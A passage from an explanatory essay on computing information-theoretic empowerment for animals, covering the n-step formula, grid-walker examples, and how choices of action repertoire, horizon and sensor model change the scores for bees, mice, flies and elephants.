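# Choosing horizons, action channels and sensory models for computing animal empowerment

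## What does an empowerment score say about an animal?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what it later senses. An agent is anything that acts and senses, such as a robot, a simulated creature or a mouse. Empowerment is measured in bits, and its mathematics comes from information theory, the study of how much a signal can carry from a sender to a receiver. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, proposed the measure in *Empowerment* in 2005. They wanted one function that could rate an agent's situation without being redesigned for each new case, and that would be "applicable to all species". They began with quantities that each matter to only one kind of agent, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's standing in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Having more of any of these gives the agent more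 options, so they set out to measure the options.

For an animal, options matter partly because others can take them away. A fence can cut an elephant off from half the land it used to walk, and a builder who seals a gap in a wall shuts out the mice. An elephant can't tell us what it had wanted to do there, as a person could. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) points out that self-reporting is an essential way of learning about human wellbeing but is hard to apply to other animals, so animal welfare science relies mostly on physiological and behavioural signs. These signs can show that an animal is in pain or that it avoids something, but they don't provide a full list of its goals. Empowerment can be computed without such a list.

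The question has become more pressing because an AI system can harm animals as a side effect of an unrelated task. *AI Alignment*, a paper co-written by the philosopher Peter Singer, argues that proposals for aligning AI with human values largely disregard animals. Some methods do make a system take account of others. The method in *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), for instance, assumes a probability distribution over value functions, which represent how good each outcome would be for whoever it affects, but that distribution is hard to supply for a honeybee.

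### Bits and channels

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Four equally likely answers carry two bits, eight carry three, and *k* of them carry log₂ *k*. When the answers are not equally likely, the general formula is the entropy,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which is the average uncertainty about *X*, in bits, before anyone observes it. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action *A* and a later sensor reading *S*,

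$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A),$$

where the second term is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the action is known.

Suppose a mouse turns left or right at a fork, then senses which arm it is in. If it turns each way half the time and senses the arm perfectly, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two arms look, smell and feel the same, it is 0. If the mouse confuses the arms one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. If the sensing is perfect but the mouse turns left nine times out of ten, the mutual information is about 0.47 bits, because what the mouse senses is mostly predictable in advance.

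That last figure depends on the mouse's habits, and empowerment is supposed to be free of them. The remedy is channel capacity. A channel is anything that turns a signal sent into a signal received, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input could produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an animal's actions, through the world, to its own later sensor readings. A mouse that tends to turn left has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as a mouse with no preference, because it could turn right as often as left.

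### The n-step formula

One action is often too little to tell situations apart, so the usual version looks at sequences of *n* actions and reads the sensors after the last. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, give the formula for this *n*-step empowerment. With the starting state *r* written in, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a^n)} \sum_{a^n,\,s} p(a^n)\,p(s\mid a^n,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s\mid a^n,r)}{\sum_{b^n} p(b^n)\,p(s\mid b^n,r)}.$$

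Here *aⁿ* is a sequence of *n* actions (*bⁿ* runs over the same sequences), *s* is the reading at the end, and *p(s | aⁿ, r)* is the probability of that reading if the animal starts in *r* and carries out *aⁿ*. These probabilities make up the world model. The fraction is the probability of a reading after one particular sequence divided by its average probability over all sequences. If every sequence leads to the same readings with the same probabilities, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the score are both 0, however many actions the animal has.

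The formula is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions at the start and does not react to anything it senses on the way. Animals do react, as when a honeybee corrects its course in a gusty wind. A bee that could not would end up scattered over much the same area whichever sequence it picked. In the closed-loop version, later actions may depend on earlier readings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey chapter *Empowerment*, report a worked example in which feedback raised the score. They nevertheless expected it to make little difference in most scenarios while requiring much more computation, and most of the work they survey is open-loop. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, compare the two definitions and prefer the closed-loop one because it is more general. The closed-loop definition also includes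 the readings along the way as well as the final one.

### Counting end states

Without chance, the formula collapses into something much simpler. Each sequence then leads to exactly one reading, so whoever knows the sequence knows the reading, and *H(S | A)* is zero. What remains to maximise is *H(S)*. Entropy is largest when all the possible readings are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange that, by picking one sequence for each reading it can reach and choosing among those with equal probability. So in a deterministic world

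$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \log_2(\text{number of distinguishable end states}).$$

The standard example, from *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, is a walker on an endless square grid. At each step the walker moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put, and its sensor reports its exact position. After *n* steps it can be in any cell at most *n* moves away, because it can use up spare steps by standing still. There are 4*d* cells exactly *d* moves away, so the total, counting the starting cell, is 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1.

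| Steps *n* | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 20,201 | 14.30 |

Most of the sequences are redundant because many routes end in the same cell. The logarithm also makes the scores easy to misread. Each extra bit represents a doubling of the number of destinations, so removing half of the walker's destinations always lowers the score by exactly one bit. At 100 steps, the walker would lose about ten thousand destinations, but its score would fall by only 7 percent, from 14.30 to 13.30.

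The rule counts only distinguishable end states, so influence that an agent cannot perceive adds nothing to its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by putting a box on the grid and computing five-step scores around it. When the walker cannot move the box, the score close to the box falls from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86, or 58 cells instead of 61, whether or not the walker senses the box. When the walker can push the box and sense where it is, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits, the same as for ten steps on the empty grid, because an end state now consists of both the walker's position and the box's. When the walker can push the box but not sense it, the score is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though the walker changes the world just as much as when it senses the box.

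On the empty grid every cell gives the same score, but in a maze the score depends on the cell. In the same paper's 10 × 10 maze, a walker with the same body throughout has a five-step empowerment of 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells, where it can reach 11 cells, and 5.52 bits in the best placed, where it can reach 46. To give the empowerment of a house mouse, one therefore has to say where the mouse is or average over the places where it might be. Salge and colleagues call the value for a particular location state-dependent empowerment.

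A modeller can also ignore the starting state altogether, but this can change the score. For example, a mouse might have two doors, with the left leading to food and the right to the nest on half the days, and the reverse on the other half. Pooling all the days gives a score of zero, because each door leads to each room half the time, while scoring the two kinds of day separately gives 1 bit for each. In general, using more information about the starting state can raise the average score but never lowers it.

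### What the body could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest picturing the agent without its controller, leaving only the body as an "empty shell". Empowerment describes that shell in its surroundings and does not depend on the animal's hunger, fear or habits. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can realise more outcomes, even if it never leaves the garage. If a mouse never crosses the open floor for fear of the cat, the far side of the room still counts towards its score, as long as the modeller has included running among its actions.

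Empowerment counts every distinguishable end state equally. This makes it usable for an animal with no stated goals, but it also means the score ignores which states the animal needs. Suppose the walker is an elephant, and one of the 20,201 cells within 100 steps holds the only water. If a fence cuts off only that cell, the elephant's score falls by 0.00007 bits, the same as if the fence had cut off a cell of bare ground.

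*Keep Your Options Open* gives a partial answer. A predator that chases its prey spends time and energy, which lowers its empowerment in the short term. If it catches and eats the prey, it lives longer, which raises its empowerment over a longer period. Death reduces empowerment to zero because every action then has the same effect. By the same reasoning, the lost water would show up as a large fall, provided that the horizon is long enough for the elephant to die of thirst and the world model includes thirst. With a short horizon, the figure would still be 0.00007.

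Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of power. Their own measure, for humans, takes a wide set of possible goals and adds up how reliably a person could attain each. When someone can attain any of *k* goals for certain, the measure equals log₂ *k*, the same as empowerment with *k* distinguishable end states. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain or people choose imperfectly, because the newer one includes a model of how a person behaves when pursuing a given goal. That seems an improvement for people, but for an animal it brings back the original difficulty of specifying what a worm, for example, might be after and how it goes about getting it.

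Salge and colleagues argue that having options is valuable to an animal because it leaves the animal prepared. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be free than imprisoned. The argument treats empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, which is itself a proxy for future fitness. They therefore hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. They acknowledge that neither their chapter nor earlier work argues for this conclusively. Inferring that an animal is well placed because it has many options is thus a plausible conjecture that relies on both proxies.

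### What someone has to decide first

The formula is the same for every agent, but it gives no number until someone specifies seven things. The table lists them for the grid walker and for the Sony AIBO robot dog in *Keep Your Options Open*. The dog lay on a desk, tilted its head every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, while the experimenters occasionally placed a book there and removed it.

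| Choice | Grid walker | Robot dog |
|---|---|---|
| Action repertoire: the actions available at each step | Four moves and staying put | Tilts of the head, in bins |
| Sensor model: what the agent registers of the world | Its own position, without error | A noisy infrared distance reading |
| Resolution: the smallest difference that makes two readings | One cell | The width of a bin |
| Step length: the real time that one action takes | None | Two seconds |
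| Number of steps *n* | 1 to 100 in the examples above | 1 |
| World model: the probability of each result | Every move succeeds | Frequencies over 1,000 actions |
| Starting state | Any cell, all being alike | Book present or absent |

The robot dog shows how much an empowerment score can depend on a setting that looks like a technicality, in this case the number of bins for the tilts and the distance readings. Klyubin and colleagues tried various numbers of bins without using any knowledge of the book, and got scores from 0.52 to 2.03 bits from one recording of one robot. Those scores correspond to roughly one and a half and four cleanly distinguishable outcomes.

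Some of the choices also limit the score. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of possible sensor readings. An animal modelled with eight possible readings can score at most 3 bits, whatever its body can do.

The horizon is the real time that the score covers, calculated as the number of steps multiplied by the step length. Klyubin and colleagues call it the "main free variable" of the model. That makes sense for the agents they studied, because whoever builds a simulated walker also builds its actions and sensors, leaving little to choose except the horizon. For a mouse, researchers must decide every row of the table, including whether a twitch of the whiskers is an action, and then estimate the probabilities in the world model from a real mouse.

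### One scale for every organism

Since 2005, researchers have aimed for empowerment to cover all species. Salge and colleagues write that, because the measure is universal, it "can in principle" compare the average empowerment of different organisms, and that an agent's empowerment remains comparable even if its body changes completely. If this held without qualification, one could put the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* (a worm about a millimetre long), the honeybee, the house mouse and the African elephant on a single scale.

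The claim holds in the sense that the formula applies to anything with actions and sensor readings, and always gives an answer in bits. But the example given for it is modest. A digital organism evolves in simulation for some generations, and the modeller asks whether its empowerment has increased and whether a new sensor helped. The world and the modeller stay the same, and the modeller can keep the time step, horizon and resolution fixed, so a difference in score reflects a difference between the organisms. Comparing average scores also requires a probability for each state the organism might be in. In a simulation, the modeller can define those states once for all the organisms, but an elephant and a worm face different sets of situations.

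The empowerment formula does not prevent modellers from comparing scores computed over different horizons. If one modeller scores a walker over five steps and another scores an identical walker over ten, the second score is 1.86 bits higher because the walker can reach more than three times as many cells. This error is easy to spot and correct because both walkers move on the same grid and a step is the same for each. A worm and an elephant have no common grid, so modellers must define a step for each animal before they can score both over the same number of steps.

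## What should count as an action the animal can choose?

Computing an animal's empowerment step by step requires a list of what it can do in one step. The grid walker's inventors chose its five actions. For real animals, biologists have listed anywhere from four behaviours to more than a hundred, and the length of the list seems to depend at least as much on the method as on the animal.

The number of actions limits the empowerment score. An animal with *k* actions has *kⁿ* sequences of *n* actions, so its *n*-step empowerment cannot exceed *n* log₂ *k* bits. An agent with four actions can have at most 2 bits per step, as Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Impoverished Empowerment*. Scores are usually lower than this limit because of noise and because many sequences have the same result. The walker in Anthony and colleagues' simulations has four moves and cannot stand still. Its 64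 sequences of three moves lead to only 16 cells, so its score is 4 bits, below the limit of 6.

### Lists made by observers

An ethogram is an observer's catalogue of an animal's behaviours. The observer separates the behaviours by eye, for instance counting walking as one and grooming as another. For *Slumber in a cell* (2020), researchers filmed honeybees inside comb cells and sorted what they saw into four categories by body movement, breathing rate and surface temperature. *Changes in Honeybee Behavior Parameters under the Influence of the E-Field* (2021) lists six behaviours: walking, grooming, flight, stillness, contact with other bees and wing movement. *Parasite infection accelerates age polyethism in young honey bees* (2016) lists 13, the most common behaviours of caged bees.

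The researchers cut each list to suit a question, so the lists are not competing estimates of how much a honeybee can do. *About Ethograms*, a guide for people who study mice, presents this kind of selection as good practice, since an observer who ignores irrelevant behaviours can record the rest much faster. But a modeller who borrowed the six-item list would have a model bee unable to forage or build comb. *Honey bee behaviours within the hive* (Siefert, Buling and Grünewald, 2021) includes both among the behaviours of individual workers, along with storing and ripening food, nursing the brood, regulating temperature, hygiene and defence. Even these are broad headings, and building comb alone takes many separate movements.

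Splitting one item into several raises the count without any change in the animal. In the six-item list, grooming covers cleaning of the body surface, the antennae and the tongue. Counting those separately makes eight behaviours and raises the ceiling from 2.58 to 3 bits per action. *Behavioral variation across the days and lives of honey bees* (2022) notes that an observer's labels are easy to interpret, but that different observers apply them differently and every behaviour has to fit a category chosen beforehand. Datta (2019), in *Understanding the composition of behavior*, observes that people nearly always pick categories that match behaviours they already have words for.

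### Units found in video

A computer can look for the units instead. For *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies* (2014), Berman, Choi and colleagues filmed 59 male and 51 female flies for an hour each, at 100 frames per second. Their program turned every image so that the fly faced the same way, then reduced each image from 40,000 pixels to 50 numbers describing the fly's posture. It measured how strongly each number fluctuated at 25 frequencies, which helps to tell a fast rub of the legs from a slow one. It then arranged all the moments of film on a flat map, with similar movements close together.

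The flies tended to linger at particular spots on this map, which appear as peaks in the density of points. Footage from each spot showed one recognisable behaviour, such as running or grooming the head. The researchers drew borders along the valleys between the peaks, which gave 122 regions.

The count of 122 regions depends on how much the program blurs the map before it looks for peaks. More blur would merge neighbouring peaks, and less would split them. Berman and colleagues found that the differences between males and females held up over a wide range of blur, but this doesn't show that 122 is the right number of behaviours. The flies also spent about half their time moving quickly across the map without settling into any repeatable behaviour, so a modeller who takes the 122 regions as the repertoire leaves out much of what they did.

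The usual method for mice, Motion Sequencing (MoSeq), comes from Datta's laboratory at Harvard. A depth camera above the arena records the mouse's changing shape, and a statistical model identifies short movements that recur and follow one another in a partly predictable order. Datta calls these movements syllables. A syllable might be a bob of the head to the left or a particular way of rearing up, and lasts about 0.3 seconds on average. Unlike the fly map, MoSeq assigns every frame to exactly one syllable. If a mouse walks and chews at the same time, the combination requires its own syllable, so behaviours that can overlap make the list longer.

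In a typical half hour in a featureless bucket, about 40 syllables cover 95 percent of what a mouse does. But Datta says there is "no fixed answer" to how many syllables there are, because the model finds more as it gets more data. Researchers also set the rough timescale on which the model searches, and the average syllable can last from 0.1 seconds to more than a second. Dividing behavior more finely therefore changes both the length of an action and the number of actions.

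Researchers then drop the rare syllables. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) kept 62 of the 89 syllables MoSeq found, those that appeared at least five times in every session. *Thyroid hormone remodels cortex to coordinate body-wide metabolism and exploration* (2024) kept the 47 syllables that each made up more than 1 percent of all occurrences. Such rules make sense when a statistical analysis needs enough examples of each syllable. They are harder to defend for empowerment, because the recordings show that mice could make the 27 movements the striatal study discarded.

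An ethogram may not be simply a coarser version of a syllable list, so a modeller may not be able to produce one by grouping syllables into a shorter list. In *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* (2025), researchers defined approaching and leaving another mouse by the distance between the two animals, then compared these behaviours with runs of three syllables. Individual runs did not map onto specific behaviours.

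### Commands to joints and muscles

A modeller can also list the commands that move the body instead of listing behaviours. Neuroscientists have built physics simulations of flies and rodents in which a program can drive each joint separately. Klyubin and colleagues used a much simpler simulation of a cart that balances a pole, where the only control is a force that pushes the cart one way or the other. The units in such a model are the joints or muscles, and the modeller decides how many settings each one has.

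The number of possible commands grows very quickly with the number of joints, because the settings of different joints combine. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that one can always write several actuators (the parts of an agent that act) as a single actuator whose actions are all the combinations of theirs. Ten joints that can each bend, straighten or hold still give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 commands, which limits empowerment to at most 15.8 bits per step. Five settings per joint give 9.8 million commands and raise the limit to 23.2 bits.

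Many of these commands would make a mouse twitch or fall over, and crossing a room would take a long, well-timed series of them. How much the commands add to the empowerment score depends on what the model lets the mouse sense. If it senses only its location, all the combinations of commands that leave it in the same place count as one. If it also senses its joints, every posture is a separate end state, so a mouse confined to a shoebox could get a high score from its postures alone.

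### Counts for particular animals

The table gives the lowest and highest counts from these studies, with the ceiling that each would put on a single action.

| Animal | Low count | High count | Ceiling per action (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 4 behaviours inside comb cells (*Slumber in a cell*) | 13 common behaviours in cages (*Parasite infection accelerates age polyethism in young honey bees*) | 2.00 to 3.70 |
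| House mouse | About 40 syllables, covering 95% of half an hour (Datta) | 89 syllables before trimming (*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*) | 5.32 to 6.48 |
| Fruit fly | 104 regions that over 50 of the 59 males visited (Berman and colleagues) | 122 regions in all (Berman and colleagues) | 6.70 to 6.93 |

The fruit fly has a higher behaviour count than the mouse, and the mouse's count is several times the honeybee's, surely because the counting methods differed. The honeybee counts come from people watching for a few chosen behaviours, while the others come from programs that kept splitting movements as long as the data allowed. When observers try to catalogue everything a social insect does, their lists are as long as those for many mammals, or longer.

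A fair comparison needs the same recording and the same analysis for every animal. *A framework for studying behavioral evolution by reconstructing ancestral repertoires* (2021) did this for 561 flies of six closely related species, recording each fly alone in the same kind of chamber for an hour. Berman and colleagues think their method could work "from worms to mice to humans", because only the step that summarises posture is specific to the fly. But 50-number summaries of a worm's posture and a mouse's would not capture equally fine differences, and the count of actions depends on such differences.

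None of these studies counted behaviours for *C. elegans* or the elephant, but the ceiling on empowerment could vary widely with how actions are defined. A coarse list for the worm might be crawl forwards, crawl backwards, turn and stop, which allows at most 2 bits per action. The worm moves its body with 95 muscle cells, and if each could be tense or slack independently, the ceiling would be 95 bits. Most of those patterns would hardly move the worm, so its empowerment would be far below that.

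An elephant's trunk has no joints, so a modeller has to decide how many separately bending sections to divide it into, and no fact about elephants settles whether to use four or eight. If each section can stay straight or bend in one of four directions, four sections give 625 postures and empowerment of at most 9.3 bits, while eight give 390,625 postures and at most 18.6 bits.

### What an extra action adds

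All of these figures are upper limits, and adding actions often raises the limit much more than it raises empowerment itself. If the grid walker can also move diagonally, it has nine actions instead of five, and after *n* steps it can be anywhere in a square of (2*n* + 1)² cells. The table compares this with two other sets of actions on the same endless grid.

| Repertoire | Actions | 1 step (bits) | 10 steps (bits) | 100 steps (bits) |
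|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, no standing still | 4 | 2.00 | 6.92 | 13.32 |
| Four moves and standing still | 5 | 2.32 | 7.79 | 14.30 |
| The same, plus four diagonal moves | 9 | 3.17 | 8.78 | 15.30 |
| The same five, plus moving up and down | 7 | 2.81 | 10.61 | 20.37 |

At ten steps, diagonal moves raise the ceiling by 8.5 bits, from 23.2 to 31.7, but the score rises only from 7.79 to 8.78. At 100 steps, they raise the ceiling by 85 bits, but the score still rises by only one bit. This is because a diagonal move takes the walker to a cell it could have reached anyway with two ordinary moves, so the area within reach roughly doubles at most.

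Moving up and down adds only two actions, but it lets the walker reach positions that no combination of the other moves could reach. This adds 2.8 bits of empowerment over ten steps and 6.1 bits over 100, assuming the walker has room overhead and can sense its height. So including flight in a bee's list of actions can matter far more than whether grooming is listed as one action or ten.

Repertoires derived from video are weak on this point. Berman and colleagues filmed their flies under a dome 2 millimetres high to prevent flying and jumping, so none of the 122 regions represents flight. That was reasonable for a study of movement on the ground, but empowerment computed from those regions would not fall if a lower ceiling stopped the fly from flying.

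Actions with the same sensed effect count as one action. Suppose a mouse has 40 syllables and senses only its position. If 30 of them, such as pausing, grooming and rearing, leave it where it is, and the other ten take it to ten different places, the mouse has 11 distinguishable results. Its one-step score is then 3.46 bits, well below the 5.32 bits it would have if all 40 results were distinguishable. By contrast, being able to push a box can raise the walker's score a lot without adding an action to the list, as long as the walker can sense the box.

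### Actions that only sometimes work

A mouse can climb only where there is something to climb, and a walker cannot go north through a fence. A modeller can remove the blocked action from the list in that state, or leave it on the list and let it fail. Anthony and colleagues let it fail, so their walker carries out the move but stays in its cell. This choice can determine whether a fence reduces the animal's computed empowerment.

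A walker that has four moves and cannot stand still gets the same score right beside a long straight fence as on open ground. On open ground, every move takes it from a black square to a white one or back, as on a chessboard, so after ten moves it is always on its starting colour and can be in any of 121 cells. The fence removes all the cells on the far side, but the walker can now waste a step by pushing against it, which lets it finish on the other colour too. The gains and losses cancel exactly, leaving 121 cells and a score of 6.92 bits in both cases. The same happens for any number of steps.

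If the modeller removes the blocked move instead, the walker beside the fence can reach only 66 cells and scores 6.04 bits, so the fence lowers its empowerment by 0.87 bits. The reduction is also 0.87 bits if the walker can stand still, whether the blocked move fails or is removed. In simulations by Anthony and colleagues, several of the selected routes wasted a step pushing against a wall on the way through a doorway. It therefore makes sense for a modeller who cares about fences to include standing still as an action. This is plausible for real animals, since MoSeq finds several distinct ways of pausing in mice.

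Energy limits actions in a similar way. An elephant's list of actions may include running, but the elephant cannot run all day. A model can represent this by including the animal's energy in the starting state and making moves fail once the energy runs out. Over ten steps, a walker with enough energy for only five moves can reach 61 cells rather than 221, and its empowerment drops from 7.79 bits to 5.93.

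The energy each action uses also matters. Suppose the walker has ten units of energy, and a diagonal move uses two units while a straight move uses one. The diagonal moves then add no empowerment over ten steps, because the walker can reach the same cells with straight moves for the same energy. The one-bit gain in the table therefore assumes that a diagonal move uses less energy than two straight ones.

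### What the body can do or what the animal has done

Empowerment does not depend on habits, so an action the animal never chooses counts as much as its favourite if both are on the list of possible actions. But if researchers make that list by watching the animal, its habits affect which actions are included.

The main argument for including everything the body can do is that a repertoire based on observation reflects the limits of the place where someone observed the animal. A mouse that has spent its life in a bare cage has had no chance to dig a burrow, so a repertoire based on that mouse would leave out burrowing. The empowerment score would then understate how much the cage restricts the mouse, which is a serious flaw if the score is meant to detect harm.

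The choice of action repertoire also affects which surroundings give the highest empowerment. Salge and colleagues simulated agents that rebuilt a world made of blocks while seeking high empowerment, and agents with different bodies built noticeably different worlds. If a researcher lists the wrong actions for an animal, it could get a high score in a place that suits it badly.

A generous list, by contrast, includes options that the animal might never be able to use. A body can in principle perform any sequence of joint commands, but a mouse could plan, or even discover, very few of them. Anthony and colleagues make a related objection to the standard calculation, which searches every sequence of actions. They think an organism is highly unlikely to be able to do this, and they propose limiting how many sequences the agent keeps.

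Their method groups sequences with similar results and keeps one from each group. When they allowed the walker 16 of its 64 three-step sequences, the walker kept one route to each of the 16 end cells and lost no empowerment. When they allowed it 12, it lost the four cells that the most sequences lead to. On open ground, these are the cells next to the start, each reached by nine sequences. A usage threshold for syllables instead discards what the animal rarely does and keeps what is common. So "a limited repertoire" can mean nearly opposite things, and the simulations do not show which is closer to how an animal's memory works.

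Evidence from mice suggests a compromise. When researchers exposed mice to the smell of a fox, the mice began to freeze and keep away from it. Datta reports that they used no new syllables, but put those of ordinary exploration in a different order. If this is true more generally, a list of observed units can cover much unobserved behaviour, provided that the modeller allows the units in any order the body can manage.

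The usual order of the syllables belongs in the model only if it is a physical limit rather than a habit. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, changed the order in which mice used their syllables but not the syllables themselves. This suggests the order comes at least partly from the brain's control of the body, which empowerment sets aside. Some orders must still be physically impossible, but a modeller can't identify them from recordings of what mice normally do.

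The compromise also depends on where the recordings come from. In the fly study, nearly all the males visited 104 of the 122 regions, and the other 18 made up less than 3 percent of the activity. Filming more flies under the same dome would probably have added little, but a taller dome would have added flight. Pooling observations from varied surroundings, including wild ones, seems better than collecting more hours in a single arena. For the honeybee, that would mean filming on flowers as well as in the hive.

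### The bee or the colony

For honeybees, we also have to decide whether the actor is the worker or the colony. Siefert and colleagues note that a colony's survival and development depend on the combined behaviours of its individuals. Many bees work together to choose a new nest site or keep the brood warm, so neither is an action that a single worker can choose.

One could treat the colony as one agent whose actions are all the combinations of its members' behaviours. With 13 behaviours per bee, empowerment is at most 3.7 bits for one worker and, if it matters which bee does what, 37,000 bits for a colony of 10,000. If it matters only how many bees are doing each behaviour, the colony's maximum drops to about 131 bits.

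Both figures also assume that any worker can do any job. Workers' tasks change with age, though, and observers sort them into nurses, middle-aged bees and foragers. Infection with a parasite can speed up this schedule, as the title of *Parasite infection accelerates age polyethism in young honey bees* indicates. So there is a case for including foraging among a young nurse's options even if she will not normally forage for some time.

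The choice between bee and colony greatly affects what counts as a loss. If a pesticide kills one worker, her own empowerment falls to zero, while the colony's ceiling falls by 0.01 percent on the more generous count and by even less in bits on the other. If the pesticide instead leaves every worker alive but stops them from coordinating, the colony may lose the ability to move to a new nest while each bee can still walk, groom and fly as before. A modeller who chooses the colony must also say what it senses, because no bee receives the readings from all 10,000 members' eyes and antennae.

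## What should count as something the animal can sense?

No animal senses everything a modeller knows about its surroundings. Someone who simulates a mouse in a kitchen knows where every crumb is, where the cat is and what lies behind the fridge, while the mouse has to rely on its nose, ears, whiskers and rather poor eyesight. Empowerment counts only outcomes that the agent can tell apart, so the mouse's score depends on whether the modeller uses the full description of the kitchen or only what the mouse can sense.

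The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts in it. His best-known example is a tick, which waits on a stem until it smells butyric acid from a passing mammal and is unaffected by most of the meadow. Salge and colleagues trace the idea behind empowerment, that an agent's actions and senses form one loop, to Uexküll's 1909 work. Klyubin and colleagues took a similar idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive places in terms of what they can do there.

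The modeller's knowledge can affect both which starting situations the calculation keeps apart and which outcomes it counts as different. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues call a score "objective" if it uses the true state of the world, and "subjective" if it uses only what the agent could have learnt from its own past readings. For the mouse whose two doors swap rooms from day to day, the objective score is 1 bit. The subjective score is also 1 bit if the mouse can smell which kind of day it is, and 0 if it can't. A modeller who limits the mouse to its own senses when distinguishing outcomes, but gives it perfect knowledge of the starting situation, mixes the objective and subjective views.

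### A box that moves and a box that doesn't

The pushable-box experiment isolates the effect of a sensor because the world stays the same while the walker gains or loses the ability to sense the box. Klyubin and colleagues looked five steps ahead, but two steps are enough to show the effect. In this example, the box starts in the cell immediately east of the walker. Without the box, the walker could reach 13 cells in two steps, and its empowerment would be 3.70 bits.

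| Box | Walker does not sense the box | Walker senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 11 end states, 3.46 bits | 11 end states, 3.46 bits |
| Pushable | 13 end states, 3.70 bits | 16 end states, 4.00 bits |

A fixed box blocks its own cell and the one behind it, which leaves 11 cells. Sensing the box adds nothing to the walker's empowerment, because the box stays in the same place whatever the walker does.

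If the walker can push the box, it can again reach all 13 cells, and it can reach three of them with the box either moved or left in place. It can get to the cell north-east of its starting cell by going north and then east, which leaves the box alone, or by going east and then north, which pushes the box. It can also finish in the cell to the south-east, or back in its starting cell, with or without having moved the box. Only a walker that senses the box can tell the two outcomes apart.

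Salge and colleagues conclude that a walker that can no longer move the box might as well lose the ability to sense it. That would be a strange conclusion to apply to animals, since a mouse can't move an owl but does better if it can see one. The open-loop formula misses this benefit because nothing the mouse sees along the way can change its moves. To count it, the modeller has to include the owl in what the mouse knows at the start, or use the closed-loop version. Animals use their senses largely for steering, so the open-loop formula probably undervalues those senses.

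### Sensors fitted to a place

Klyubin and colleagues also asked which sensor would give a walker the most empowerment. They put a source in the middle of an infinite grid, and its signal weakened with distance, as a smell does. They gave the walker its usual five moves and computed its empowerment over four steps. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points, each at a fixed position relative to the walker, within a 21 × 21 square of cells around it. The sensor registered only which point had the strongest signal.

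A program started with five random sensors, made altered copies by adding or deleting points, and kept the best five in each generation. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, and there were at least ten runs for each starting place. When the walker started up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact blobs of points roughly where the source would be, which gave the walker an approximate position. When it started 12 or more cells away, the best sensors were thin arcs that gave only the direction of the source. Arcs also appeared at shorter distances, but they scored lower there.

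The scores help to explain the change. In four steps the walker can reach 41 cells, so a sensor that gave its exact position would yield 5.36 bits anywhere. In the first version of the experiment, which Klyubin and colleagues published in 2005, the best sensor for a walker at the source yielded 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 readings. For a walker 20 cells east and 20 north of the source, the best sensor yielded only 2.81 bits, equivalent to seven readings. Four steps hardly change the direction of a source that far away, so extra sampling points would have added little information.

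The researchers suggest that such a principle might help explain why animals in different niches have such different senses. An animal living in permanent darkness, for example, would lose no empowerment by losing its eyes, and would save the energy they use. But the program selected sensors directly for empowerment, so the experiment shows what such selection would produce, not whether natural selection works similarly. The switch at 12 cells probably also depends partly on the size of the square, which extends only ten cells from the walker. A larger square would presumably move the switch outwards.

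How much a sensor adds to an animal's empowerment depends on where the animal is. A mouse's eyes can raise its empowerment in a lit kitchen and add nothing in a dark burrow.

### Resolution, range and noise

The grid walker usually has a perfect sensor. The table shows its score on an open grid when the sensor is worse in one respect at a time. In the third row, the walker starts at a landmark and senses its exact position only within five cells of that landmark.

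| Sensor | 10 steps (bits) | 100 steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position everywhere | 7.79 | 14.30 |
| Position to the nearest 2 × 2 block of cells | 6.04 | 12.33 |
| Exact position near the landmark, "out of range" beyond | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Exact position, but no reading half the time | 3.89 | 7.15 |

Coarser resolution merges outcomes by grouping cells into blocks of four, so the walker loses about 2 bits at any long distance. A limited sensing range caps the score instead. The walker can recognise 61 cells and gets the same reading everywhere else, so adding 90 steps to its ten makes no difference. If it started more than 15 cells from the landmark, its ten-step score would be zero.

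Noise makes the reading partly random. When the sensor simply fails half the time, the walker loses half its bits. More often, noise leaves a reading that is close to the truth but not exact. If the errors follow a bell curve, and the animal's actions can vary a quantity with variance *P* against noise with variance *N*, the capacity is

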